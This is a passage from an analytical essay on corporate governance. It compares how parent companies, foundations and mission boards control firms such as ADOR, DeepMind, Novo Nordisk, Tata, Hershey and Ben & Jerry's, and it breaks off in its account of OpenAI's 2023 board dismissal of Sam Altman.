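Min's account suggests that HYBE kept close control of those contracts. Her side says that ADOR could not finalise them without approval from HYBE's legal team, finance chief and chief executive, and that in 2024 HYBE refused her request for authority to sign major contracts herself (The Korea Times' *Min Hee-jin's side says HYBE had final say over NewJeans contracts* (2026)). She was answering HYBE's claim that she was responsible for unfair clauses in the contracts, so she had a motive to stress HYBE's role. HYBE says that Min, the members and their parents all took part in the negotiations. Even if they did, HYBE could still have had a veto over the final text.

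Written terms also protected ADOR from informal deals that Min might have made. A film company that had directed NewJeans videos published extra footage on its own channel and argued that she had agreed. In October 2026 the Seoul High Court held that her oral consent would not have been enough, because the contract required written consent. The court upheld damages of 1 billion won, according to デバク's *「イルカ誘拐団」控訴棄却、対Ador「NewJeans」MV訴訟で* (2026).

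### DeepMind's bid for independence from Google

DeepMind's dispute with Google never reached a court, and few people outside the two companies knew about it for most of the time it lasted. Google bought the London lab for $600 million in January 2014. The founders, Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, had spent much of the previous year negotiating to keep control of their work. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which covered any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created. This meant AI able to match people at intellectual tasks in general. The contract put such AI under an Ethics Board on which all three founders reportedly sat. An unnamed source told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing.

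The contract, however strong, governed a technology that did not exist yet. It gave the founders no control over DeepMind's budget and didn't protect the lab's other work. Google announced its own health division in November 2018 and said five days later that it would absorb DeepMind Health. DeepMind's partner hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or services. DeepMind said the contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent, but many of DeepMind Health's staff were angry and some planned to leave.

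DeepMind's founders had been asking for more independence since about 2015. One of their proposals was to give DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control AI this powerful. According to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, Google ended the talks in April 2021, saying the idea made no sense after all the money it had invested. A review council staffed mostly by senior Google executives would oversee the lab's future work. DeepMind said publicly only that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

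Their main leverage was the staff. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google, and that Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. Larry Page, then chief executive of Google's parent, Alphabet, was also sympathetic to Hassabis. Famous results such as the Go program AlphaGo gave the lab a public reputation that Google would not want to damage. Under Rajan and Zingales's theory, this looks like a strong position, because the people and their relationships were the critical resource.

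But an independent DeepMind would have needed roughly £740 million a year from somebody other than Alphabet. In 2019 it had revenue of £265.5 million, mostly for research it did for Alphabet, and still lost £476.6 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020). Most of its spending, some £468 million, went on about 1,000 staff (The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US$649m*). Google had just written off a £1.1 billion loan to the lab but promised further support for only about a year at a time. The lab also depended on Google's cloud infrastructure to do its research (The Next Web, 2021).

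The founders also stood to lose money by leaving, because part of what they were paid for DeepMind depended on their staying for some years. Hodson heard that Alphabet had extended that period by two years. He thought Hassabis cared about money only as a means to his work, but the work needed Google's computers, which gave Hassabis a different reason to stay.

Google owned the company and its technology, whereas Microsoft would later have only contractual rights to OpenAI's technology. The researchers had the knowledge, but they could not use most of it without machines that Google also owned. They were like the chef in Hart and Moore's example, who can cook his best dishes only in a galley that someone else owns. Google could therefore let the talks go on for years and then refuse, without dismissing anyone or going to court.

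Google has since taken closer control of DeepMind. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running the lab day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message to staff from Pichai and Hassabis. Hassabis presented the change as his own decision. Engineers interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) thought that DeepMind was losing some of its independence. Google denied this and said that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

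### Why HYBE and Google could wait

Delay usually helps whoever is already using an asset. Zong went on selling drinks and Ma went on processing payments while their foreign shareholders argued, and Google went on directing DeepMind while the founders made proposals. HYBE is the exception, since the members of NewJeans could still use their own voices and faces after they walked out, and ADOR had to sue. But ADOR needed only an order telling five famous people to stop, and concerts are easy to detect. Danone would have needed courts in a country where it kept losing to issue an order against a network of factories and distributors.

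Danone and Yahoo, the two parents that lost, were also foreign companies in China, and in both cases a Chinese authority had a say in who could hold title. The Trademark Office refused to transfer Wahaha's brand, and Ma's reason for moving Alipay was the central bank's licensing rule. So the cases can't show whether Danone and Yahoo lost because their title was weak or because they were foreign. The two causes probably can't be separated, since being foreign was part of why their title was weak. Arm, another foreign shareholder, eventually removed the head of its Chinese venture, but only after local officials registered his successor.

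A parent that depends on researchers would find HYBE's method the hardest to copy. Courts rarely hold ordinary employees to anything like a seven-year exclusive contract, and California, where many AI developers are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements not to join a competitor. That leaves Google's method of owning what researchers need for their work. It was effective when few other companies could offer comparable computing power and pay, but by 2026 several could. In one week that June, according to Nolan, OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, and Anthropic hired John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel prize for his work at DeepMind. Google has offered some of the remaining staff large bonuses to stay.

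## Foundations that own companies

Alphabet's shareholders can complain or sell their shares if it mismanages DeepMind. A foundation has no shareholders, and its board usually chooses its own successors. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Such owners are rare in the United States, where a 1969 tax law generally stops private foundations from holding more than 20% of a company's votes. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey is one of a few exceptions.

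### Control without an owner

A founder who doesn't trust his heirs, or has none, can give his shares to a foundation and write its purposes into a charter. Danish law makes the gift irrevocable.

The foundation can control the company without owning most of its capital. Novo Nordisk has two kinds of shares, and each A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share. About 24 of every 100 shares are A shares, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation's holding company, Novo Holdings, owns all of them. It also owns about four of the 76 B shares, which gives it 244 of the 316 votes. Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025* gives the exact figures as 77.3% of the votes and 28.1% of the shares.

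Hardly anyone can discipline the board of such a foundation. A bidder can't buy control of the company, and the other shareholders can't outvote the foundation. The Danish regulator can replace foundation directors for gross violations, but not for poor profits, and outsiders generally have no standing to sue. The directors also have little money at stake. Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation directors earned a fixed fee of about $13,000 a year on average, a third of what directors of listed companies got. Their average age was 64, so few were trying to impress a future employer.

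Danish foundation-owned companies have been about as profitable on average as other Danish companies, with steadier earnings, although standard economic theory predicts that they will do badly. The comparison is imperfect because foreign buyers often take over the most profitable of the other companies, which then drop out of the figures, while foundations usually refuse to sell. Smaller foundation-owned companies tend to be less profitable than their peers.

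Thomsen and his co-authors have also found that foundation-owned companies survive longer, borrow less and replace their managers less often than other companies. The foundations' refusal to sell presumably explains some of the longer survival, since a takeover often ends a company's separate existence. The low turnover of managers could mean either that the foundations are patient or that nobody is checking on the managers.

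### Managerial distance

*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) suggests using managerial distance to tell patient foundations from inattentive ones. Managerial distance is the extent to which a foundation's board stays out of the company's affairs and can judge its results from outside. It is lowest where the same people sit on both boards and the foundation has no staff or office of its own. If such a foundation owned Calder, the same people might approve the chief executive's plan as Calder's directors and then, as the foundation's board, judge whether they had been strict enough with him.

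To measure distance, the two researchers looked for six features and gave a point for each:

- No more than two of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.
- The company has outside shareholders, but its shares are not listed.
- The company has shares on the stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation and the company have different addresses.
- The foundation's charter includes a general charitable purpose.

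A company's outside shares are either listed or not, so the maximum score is five. The 2018 version of the study renamed the score the Foundation Governance Index and applied it to 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. The average return on assets was 5%, and each extra point was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, and the rest earned 3.8%.

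The most profitable companies shared a few directors with their foundation, but no more than a quarter of the foundation's board. Companies that shared none were less profitable, perhaps because the foundation knew too little to overrule management, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

The study also found that the odds of a company changing its chief executive in a given year were 1.6 times higher for each extra point, and the link seemed stronger where profits were poor. So at least some of the low turnover probably reflects boards that were too close to management.

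Distance may not have caused the higher profits, since a profitable company can more easily list its shares or pay for a separate foundation office. Hansmann and Thomsen tested this and found that distance scores from 1998 predicted profits in 2003–2008, while profits in 1998 did not predict higher scores later. But few foundations changed their structure during the study, and the effect largely disappeared when the researchers compared each company only with itself over time. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that companies with more distant foundation boards tend to be more profitable, but much weaker evidence that making a board more distant would raise profits.

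Danish savings banks provide a rougher test. A 1988 law let them become companies controlled by foundations, and the rules required most of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board too. Of the 17 banks that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor monitoring. In 2011 the Danish parliament reversed the rule, so that most of a foundation's directors could no longer sit on the bank's board. Many banks with other owners also failed in 2008, so the overlap between boards can't be the only cause.

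### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes in 2025, when the company was in trouble. Novo Nordisk had pioneered a new class of weight-loss drugs but then lost market share to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its shares fell by 56% in the year to October. BioSpace's *Novo Holdings assets fell 34% in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled* reports that the foundation's holding company attributed the 34% fall in its assets to Novo Nordisk's lower market value.

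Mike Doustdar became chief executive in August and planned to cut 11% of the workforce. Around the same time, the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, joined the company's board as an observer. Sørensen had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016.

The foundation and the company's board agreed about Doustdar but not about how many directors to replace. The board, chaired by Helge Lund, wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity. The foundation wanted a much bigger change, and didn't want to wait for the annual meeting in March. Sørensen told analysts that "it was a matter of speed and scope" (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*). He said the board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market, and called this "a huge failure".

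On 21 October the board gave in and announced a special shareholders' meeting to elect new directors, citing the foundation's majority of the votes (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Lund, his deputy and the other five independent directors would leave, while four employee representatives and Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, would stay. On 14 November shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, along with three other new directors.

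Some investors objected. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder with 1.79%, said it would abstain, according to The Financial Express' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). Mint's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025) reported that the Californian teachers' pension fund planned to vote against the changes. The foundation would have won even if every other shareholder had opposed it.

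Votes alone don't explain why the foundation replaced the board so easily, since HYBE had most of the votes in ADOR and still couldn't keep NewJeans together. The foundation's dispute was with part-time directors, and Novo Nordisk's staff were unlikely to quit in support of Lund. Doustdar, whom the staff did need to follow, had the foundation's public support. The foundation also had a replacement who had run the company for 16 years, and a holding company with 235 employees. Harrow lacked these advantages. The episode shows that a well-prepared foundation can replace a board in under a month, but it is weak evidence that one could dismiss a popular chief executive.

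The foundation's win also left it less separate from Novo Nordisk, because Sørensen now chairs both boards. Danish guidelines recommend that most of a foundation's directors should not also be directors of its subsidiaries. Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Statutory report on foundation governance* counts three of its ten directors as sitting on a subsidiary's board. The list of posts behind that count omits Sørensen's at Novo Nordisk, although the foundation cites that post as a reason he isn't independent. Including him would make the number four at most, which is still within the guideline, but the count doesn't reflect that he chairs both boards.

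The arrangement may be temporary. Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said it intended Sørensen to serve for two or three years and find a successor. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings and promised to look after the interests of all shareholders. Shareholders re-elected him in March 2026 and added three directors (Novo Nordisk, 2026).

### Tata's trusts and their trustees

Charitable trusts own about 66% of Tata Sons, the holding company of India's Tata group, which includes the software company TCS, Tata Motors and Tata Steel. Cyrus Mistry, whose family owned another 18%, became chairman of Tata Sons in 2012. His predecessor, Ratan Tata, continued to chair the main trusts, and the two men came to disagree about strategy and how much say the trusts should have. On 24 October 2016 the board of Tata Sons dismissed Mistry at a meeting, although his dismissal was not on the agenda. Ratan Tata returned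 as interim chairman.

Mistry still chaired several of the operating companies, which had their own boards and outside shareholders. Independent directors at two of them, Indian Hotels and Tata Chemicals, publicly backed him. Tata Sons had to call shareholders' meetings to remove him company by company. It won the vote easily on 13 December at TCS, where it held more than 70% of the shares. It held only about a third of several others, but Mistry resigned from their boards six days later and took his case to the courts.

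A company law tribunal rejected Mistry's claim in 2018. An appeal tribunal ordered his reinstatement in December 2019, but the Supreme Court suspended that order within weeks and ruled for Tata in March 2021. By then another chairman, Natarajan Chandrasekaran, had been running the group for four years, and Mistry had said he no longer wanted the job. The Supreme Court also upheld Tata Sons' rules giving the trusts' nominees on the board a veto over important decisions.

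Such a veto is useful only while the trustees agree on who should exercise it. After Ratan Tata died in October 2024, his half-brother Noel Tata became chair of the trusts. In September 2025 four trustees refused to renew the appointment of Vijay Singh, one of the trusts' nominees on the Tata Sons board. They complained that the nominees told them too little about what happened there. They wanted to appoint one of the four, Mehli Mistry, a cousin of Cyrus, but Noel Tata and an ally objected. In October two senior government ministers met leaders of the trusts and Tata Sons to discuss the dispute. Later that month Noel Tata and two other trustees declined to renew Mehli Mistry's trusteeship, and he left.

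The trusts' 66% stake did not help settle this argument. In an ordinary company, the shareholders could have chosen between the two camps, but when trustees appoint their own colleagues, nobody above them can make that choice. Whoever can block a renewal has a large advantage, even if the other side has the better case.

### Hershey's trustees fail to sell

Milton Hershey left control of his chocolate company to a trust that funds a school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. In 2002 the trust held about 77% of the votes and had more than half of its money in the company. The trustees decided to sell to spread their investments, as charities conventionally do. The state attorney general's office had encouraged them to diversify. When the news came out in July, Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30.

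Townspeople, factory workers and former executives held rallies and put up signs against the sale, because a buyer might close the local plants. They had no vote in the trust or the company, but they could vote for governor, and the state attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running. Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. Fisher asked a county court to stop the sale, and in early September a judge temporarily blocked it. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10–7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley. By the end of the year most of the trustees had left the board in an overhaul that Fisher's office had pressed for.

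The trustees held a large majority of Hershey's votes, yet their attempt to sell the company failed within two months of becoming public. A public official with the power to sue sided with the workers, so they didn't have to threaten to leave, as Calder's engineers might.

The legal scholars Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick estimated that the failure of the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including about $850 million that would have belonged to the trust. They treated this as a measure of how inefficient the trust's control was. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that the estimate rests on one event at one company, and that Hershey's shares outperformed its industry and the wider market over the four years around that event. Buyers also commonly pay a premium for control of well-run companies, so a jump in the share price is weak evidence of how badly the trust was doing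 its job.

Whether keeping the company served the trust's mission depends on what one takes that mission to be. The trust existed to support the school, and a sale would have given the school a larger and safer fund. But many people in Hershey thought the founder had also meant the company to support the town.

### Bosch separates the votes from the charity

The charity that owns most of Bosch, the German engineering company, couldn't have tried such a sale because it has no votes. Fried and Reiter report that the charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, holds about 94% of the capital and spends its dividends on good causes. A separate body, the Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, has 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants have the rest.

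This lets the charity concentrate on giving money away, and keeps its need for cash from determining the company's future. But the people with the votes have almost no financial stake in how they use them. Former Bosch chief executives have often led the voting body. They know the business far better than the typical charity trustee, but may find it hard to be strict with successors they helped choose. Hansmann and Thomsen would probably credit Bosch for having separate bodies, then ask how many people had worked on both sides.

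### Does foundation ownership protect a mission?

Supporters of foundation ownership say it keeps a company true to its purpose. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of companies in 28 countries in which foundation-owned firms had environmental, social and governance scores 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than other firms. This gives the claim some support, but founders who already care about these issues may be more likely to set up a foundation. The scores also cover general good conduct, so a company could score well while abandoning its founder's particular purpose.

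Foundations are clearly good at keeping a company from being sold, sometimes even when the trustees want to sell it. It is much harder to find one that has made a company give up profitable business for the sake of its mission. A foundation that never does so may be unable or unwilling to, and outsiders can easily confuse the two.

In 2002, a court stopped Hershey's trustees from acting. A foundation can also lack the votes or information it needs, or have trustees who can't agree. Stronger legal rights or better staff might solve some of these problems, but they wouldn't help a foundation whose directors have already approved the same decision as directors of the company. In 39% of the Danish companies that Hansmann and Thomsen studied, the two boards overlapped completely. Such a foundation has the power to overrule the company's board, but its directors would first have to admit their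 own mistake. The same worry applies to the OpenAI Foundation, most of whose directors also sit on the board of the company it controls.

Hansmann and Thomsen's results suggest that a foundation and its company should share only one or two directors, to carry information between the boards. However, they measured profits, and a board that watches profits closely may still neglect a mission. Keeping the boards mostly separate probably helps with both, because overseeing either requires someone willing to tell management that it is wrong.

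Fried and Reiter doubt that we can learn much from these companies about missions that cost money. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep cash flowing to the school. Three of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's four objectives are to fund research, hospitals and other good causes, which requires dividends. The other is to provide a stable basis for the company, which Fried and Reiter think the foundation does simply by keeping control. The foundation's interests are therefore close to those of other investors. Bosch avoids a clash differently, by having almost no outside investors.

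The cases mostly support them. At Novo Nordisk, both sides wanted to restore the company's growth but disagreed about which directors could do it. At Hershey, the trustees and the other shareholders both stood to gain from a sale, and the opposition came from the town. The Tata disputes were largely about who should be in charge.

These foundations still show that a body with no owners can control a large company for generations, and that investors will buy shares that give them little say. But the foundations' decisions rarely required the people who had to accept them to give up much money. Novo Nordisk's investors could complain about Sørensen and still hope that he would make them richer. If a foundation stopped Calder from selling to weapons laboratories, the other shareholders, including any engineers with shares, would lose money.

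## A mission board inside Unilever that lacked operating power

At the American ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, the board responsible for the social mission did try to make the company's owner give up money. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to leave the social mission to this board, and it could neither choose nor dismiss most of the board's members. Unilever had the staff, the factories and the money, while the board, like Harrow, had little more than legal rights.

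### The 2000 agreement

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control after it went public in 1984. The company was known for its progressive politics as well as its ice cream. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, which attracted buyers, and Unilever offered the special board to win the deal. Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said the board was permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The quotation comes from Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief that the Foundation, the company's charity, filed together with former directors.

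Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats, one of them with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine and elected their own colleagues and successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to.

The agreement gave the board "primary responsibility" for the historical social mission and for the integrity of the brand. A majority of the board could stop the chief executive from going ahead with any new product, change in standards, advertisement or trademark licence that they reasonably thought was inconsistent with the brand. The board also divided up the company's charitable donations.

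Unilever kept everything else, including finance and operations. Fried and Reiter explain that Vermont law lets the owners of some companies limit a board's powers, and that this board had only those the agreement listed. Unilever appointed the chief executive after consulting the directors. All the employees reported to him, directly or indirectly, so the board could forbid a new flavour but depended on his staff to make one.

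For two decades the two sides kept their conflicts private, though the directors sometimes considered suing. The directors say that in 2008 the chief executive wanted to close a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever dropped the plan when they objected. A veto works well in such a case because Unilever could comply by leaving the plant open.

### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders, and from about 2014 activists pressed the board to end those sales. The board, chaired from 2018 by Anuradha Mittal, decided that the sales were inconsistent with the company's values. Zinger could hardly stop selling in the territories while still selling in Israel, because Israeli law forbids companies from discriminating between customers by location. On 19 July 2021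 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

The board did not control the announcement. The chief executive, whose staff ran the website, added a promise that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not wanted this promise and had to say so in its own statement to NBC News.

Unilever's market value soon fell by almost $10 billion, from about $150 billion. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts these sales at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of the company's value. They probably explain little of the fall, and Unilever had also just published disappointing results. Its chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, but by then the company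 had also failed in a bid for GSK's consumer health business and had an activist investor, Nelson Peltz, on its board. The boycott clearly hurt Unilever, but nobody can say how much of the fall in value it caused.

Zinger sued both companies. In June 2022, six months before his licence was due to expire, Unilever settled by transferring to him the rights he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks. He now owned the business and could sell the ice cream for as long as he liked without Ben & Jerry's consent, which he had needed to renew his licence.

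The directors sued Unilever on 5 July, after the transfer had closed, and settled in December. Zinger kept the business, and Unilever promised to respect the board's responsibilities and to pay $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. Unilever later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them.

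### How the directors lost their seats

The settlement led to another dispute when Unilever rejected the groups Mittal chose. An arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable. The directors sued again in November 2024, saying that Unilever had also blocked four statements about Gaza. They later added that it had stopped an inauguration-day post criticising Donald Trump's policies. Unilever denies censoring the company.

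The directors also allege in their brief that a Unilever executive told Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, in February 2024 to "fix your board" or risk dismissal. In March 2025 Unilever told the directors that it intended to replace him within days. The agreement required Unilever to consult them in good faith, but they say it had already decided and gave them four days to respond. Unilever says that he resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Even if Unilever had consulted the directors properly, the final decision was its own, so the board could not protect a chief executive who sided with it from dismissal.

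Greenfield quit in September 2025, which Gioino attributes to Stever's removal. Cohen remained a critic with no formal role. Neither man could hurt the business as Maurice Saatchi had hurt his old agency, because people can buy ice cream without dealing with its founders. Brady (2026) reports in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* that sales grew 9% in the first nine months of 2026. The directors mention no staff walkout in their account of the dispute.

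In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping just under 20% of the shares. Magnum had told investors that the spin-off would not change Ben & Jerry's governance, according to the directors' brief. Within ten days it amended the bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which removed Mittal and two other directors from the board. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported in January that six of the eight directors had gone and that the other two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

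Magnum says the changes follow the merger agreement. The former directors reply that the agreement lets only a majority of them request a removal, and that a rule making sitting directors ineligible amounts to removing them. Magnum also accuses Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation.

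The Foundation lost its income during the same dispute. It had received more than $68 million over 24 years, but in June 2025 Unilever stopped the payments, saying that the trustees had resisted an audit. In their brief, the directors say that the audit found no wrongdoing and that Unilever has never shared the report. In July 2026 the Foundation had to leave its office in the company's building. It will suspend operations on 31 December unless it wins in court, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026) quotes Magnum as saying that it was "firmly committed" to providing funding.

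On 21 August 2026 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the lawsuit and part of an eighth. The directors had sued in the name of Ben & Jerry's. They argued that if only Unilever or its chosen chief executive could sue in the company's name, Unilever would have to sue itself and the board's rights would be illusory. Castel acknowledged a tension in the agreement but ruled that the board's listed powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The directors can still sue in their own names over missed payments and the new eligibility rules.

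The ruling came 21 months after they sued and eight months after Mittal lost her seat. Within a week, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it planned to replace the Foundation. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) lists civil rights and environmental justice among the new directors' experience, so they may well share many of their predecessors' views. Cohen said in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) that the company had appointed them improperly. A spokesperson said the merger agreement required the appointments. The lawsuit was still going on at the start of December. The claim about eligibility matters most for the new directors, because their right to choose their own successors is worth little if Magnum can rewrite the rules whenever it dislikes the board.

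### Too little or too much

Fried and Reiter call directors like Mittal "mission guardians", who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually say that guardians will do too little, gradually giving way because the company needs investors' money, its founders want it to grow and its staff own shares.

Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but think guardians may also do too much. Benefiting society is too open-ended a goal to measure, so nobody can design a bonus for it, and guardians have no financial incentive to pursue it well. If investors can't remove them either, little prevents an expensive mistake. The guardians may then harm the investors and defeat their own aim, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". At Ben & Jerry's, the directors tried to end Zinger's sales, but he ended up with a permanent right to make them.

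Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman. They think Anthropic's failsafe, which lets a large enough majority of stockholders end its trust's powers, should deter its guardians from going too far but also makes them more likely to do too little. They expect any company that installs guardians in future to include a similar failsafe. They also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would do society much good, because competitors would take on the profitable work those companies refused.

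They criticise the Ben & Jerry's board's tactics, and they also think the boycott wasn't part of its mission at all. In their reading, the historical mission covered causes such as sustainable farming, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and the company's articles called it "nonpartisan". As part of the sale in 2000, Ben & Jerry's had also agreed to help Unilever obtain the right to do business in Israel.

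The directors' brief gives a different history. In 1988 Ben & Jerry's launched a "Peace Pop" to protest against Cold War military spending. A licensing agreement also required the board's consent before the company launched products in countries with significant human rights abuses. These examples make it hard to claim that foreign politics was new to the company, but they don't show that the mission required a boycott. The agreement allowed the mission to evolve if it stayed consistent with its history, so a boycott could be read as either part of the mission or a departure from it. A board with no higher authority could choose either reading, which supports Fried and Reiter's worry even if the directors chose reasonably.

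The argument rests on the only three companies that have had such guardians. Anthropic's guardians have not yet faced a serious test, and the other two companies' guardians failed, in one case after twenty years without open conflict. The paper acknowledges that guardians might work well elsewhere for a long time. Fried also discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the paper's disputes, without saying which dispute or which side called him. Most of the paper's account of events cites court filings and news reports that others can check. The disclosure matters more for its view that the directors strayed from the mission, which is more a matter of judgement.

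### Would more power have helped?

The other explanation for the board's failure is that it had authority over the mission but not over the people and money needed to carry it out. The directors made a version of this argument in their brief, which said that Unilever's reading left the agreement "toothless". Unilever's chief executive at Ben & Jerry's could edit the board's announcement, and Unilever could hand the Israeli business to Zinger. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors, unlike OpenAI's, could not direct the company's funds or staff. In a footnote, they suggest that the directors may have misjudged the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

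If the board had also controlled operations and trademarks, it could have let the licence expire. Zinger would then have had to sell his ice cream under another name unless an Israeli court or regulator stepped in, and the directors would probably have got what they wanted. But Unilever could not have ended the boycott, so its investors might have lost even more. The board's lack of operating power is therefore a better explanation of the mission's failure than of investors' losses, which Fried and Reiter's argument about accountability explains well.

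Their claim that the directors achieved the opposite of their aim also needs to be compared with what would have happened if the board had stayed silent. Ben & Jerry's would probably have renewed the licence, and the sales would have continued. The directors lost the chance to stop them later, which is a smaller defeat than causing additional sales. It is still a version of the re-formation problem, except that the owner itself arranged for someone else to carry on the business.

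The mission suffered greater damage afterwards, when the directors lost their seats and the Foundation lost its income. Unilever had tolerated the board for two decades, so the fight over Israel probably contributed to both losses. More operating power might have protected the directors, but Unilever would have been much less likely to buy the company on those terms.

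## OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

Unlike the Ben & Jerry's directors, OpenAI's nonprofit board had authority over its company's staff and money. On Friday 17 November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

### What the board controlled

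OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Donations couldn't pay for its plans, so in 2019 the board moved the staff and the business into a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, and by 2023 it had committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the subsidiary's equity. Fried and Reiter explain that the nonprofit's directors still had full control. The directors chose their own successors, seem to have owned few or no shares, and apparently had no duty except to the nonprofit's mission of building safe artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity.

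The subsidiary was a capped-profit company, meaning that investors could earn up to a set multiple of their investment and the nonprofit would get anything above that. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a Harvard Law Review note, puts the maximum at 100 times the investment, which would be $1.3 trillion on $13 billion. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted in 2019 that the cap was "terribly constraining", according to court exhibits that GeekWire examined.

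The investors' main concession was to let the nonprofit decide, and the board did not hide its powers from them. Each investor received a written notice that they could lose everything and would be wise to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The notice also said that the company's duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

Microsoft had no seat on the board, but its agreement gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to partners and any merger. The board could still dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft.

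### Why the directors acted

The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at the company. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (October 2025), he says this only became feasible after several directors had left and most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

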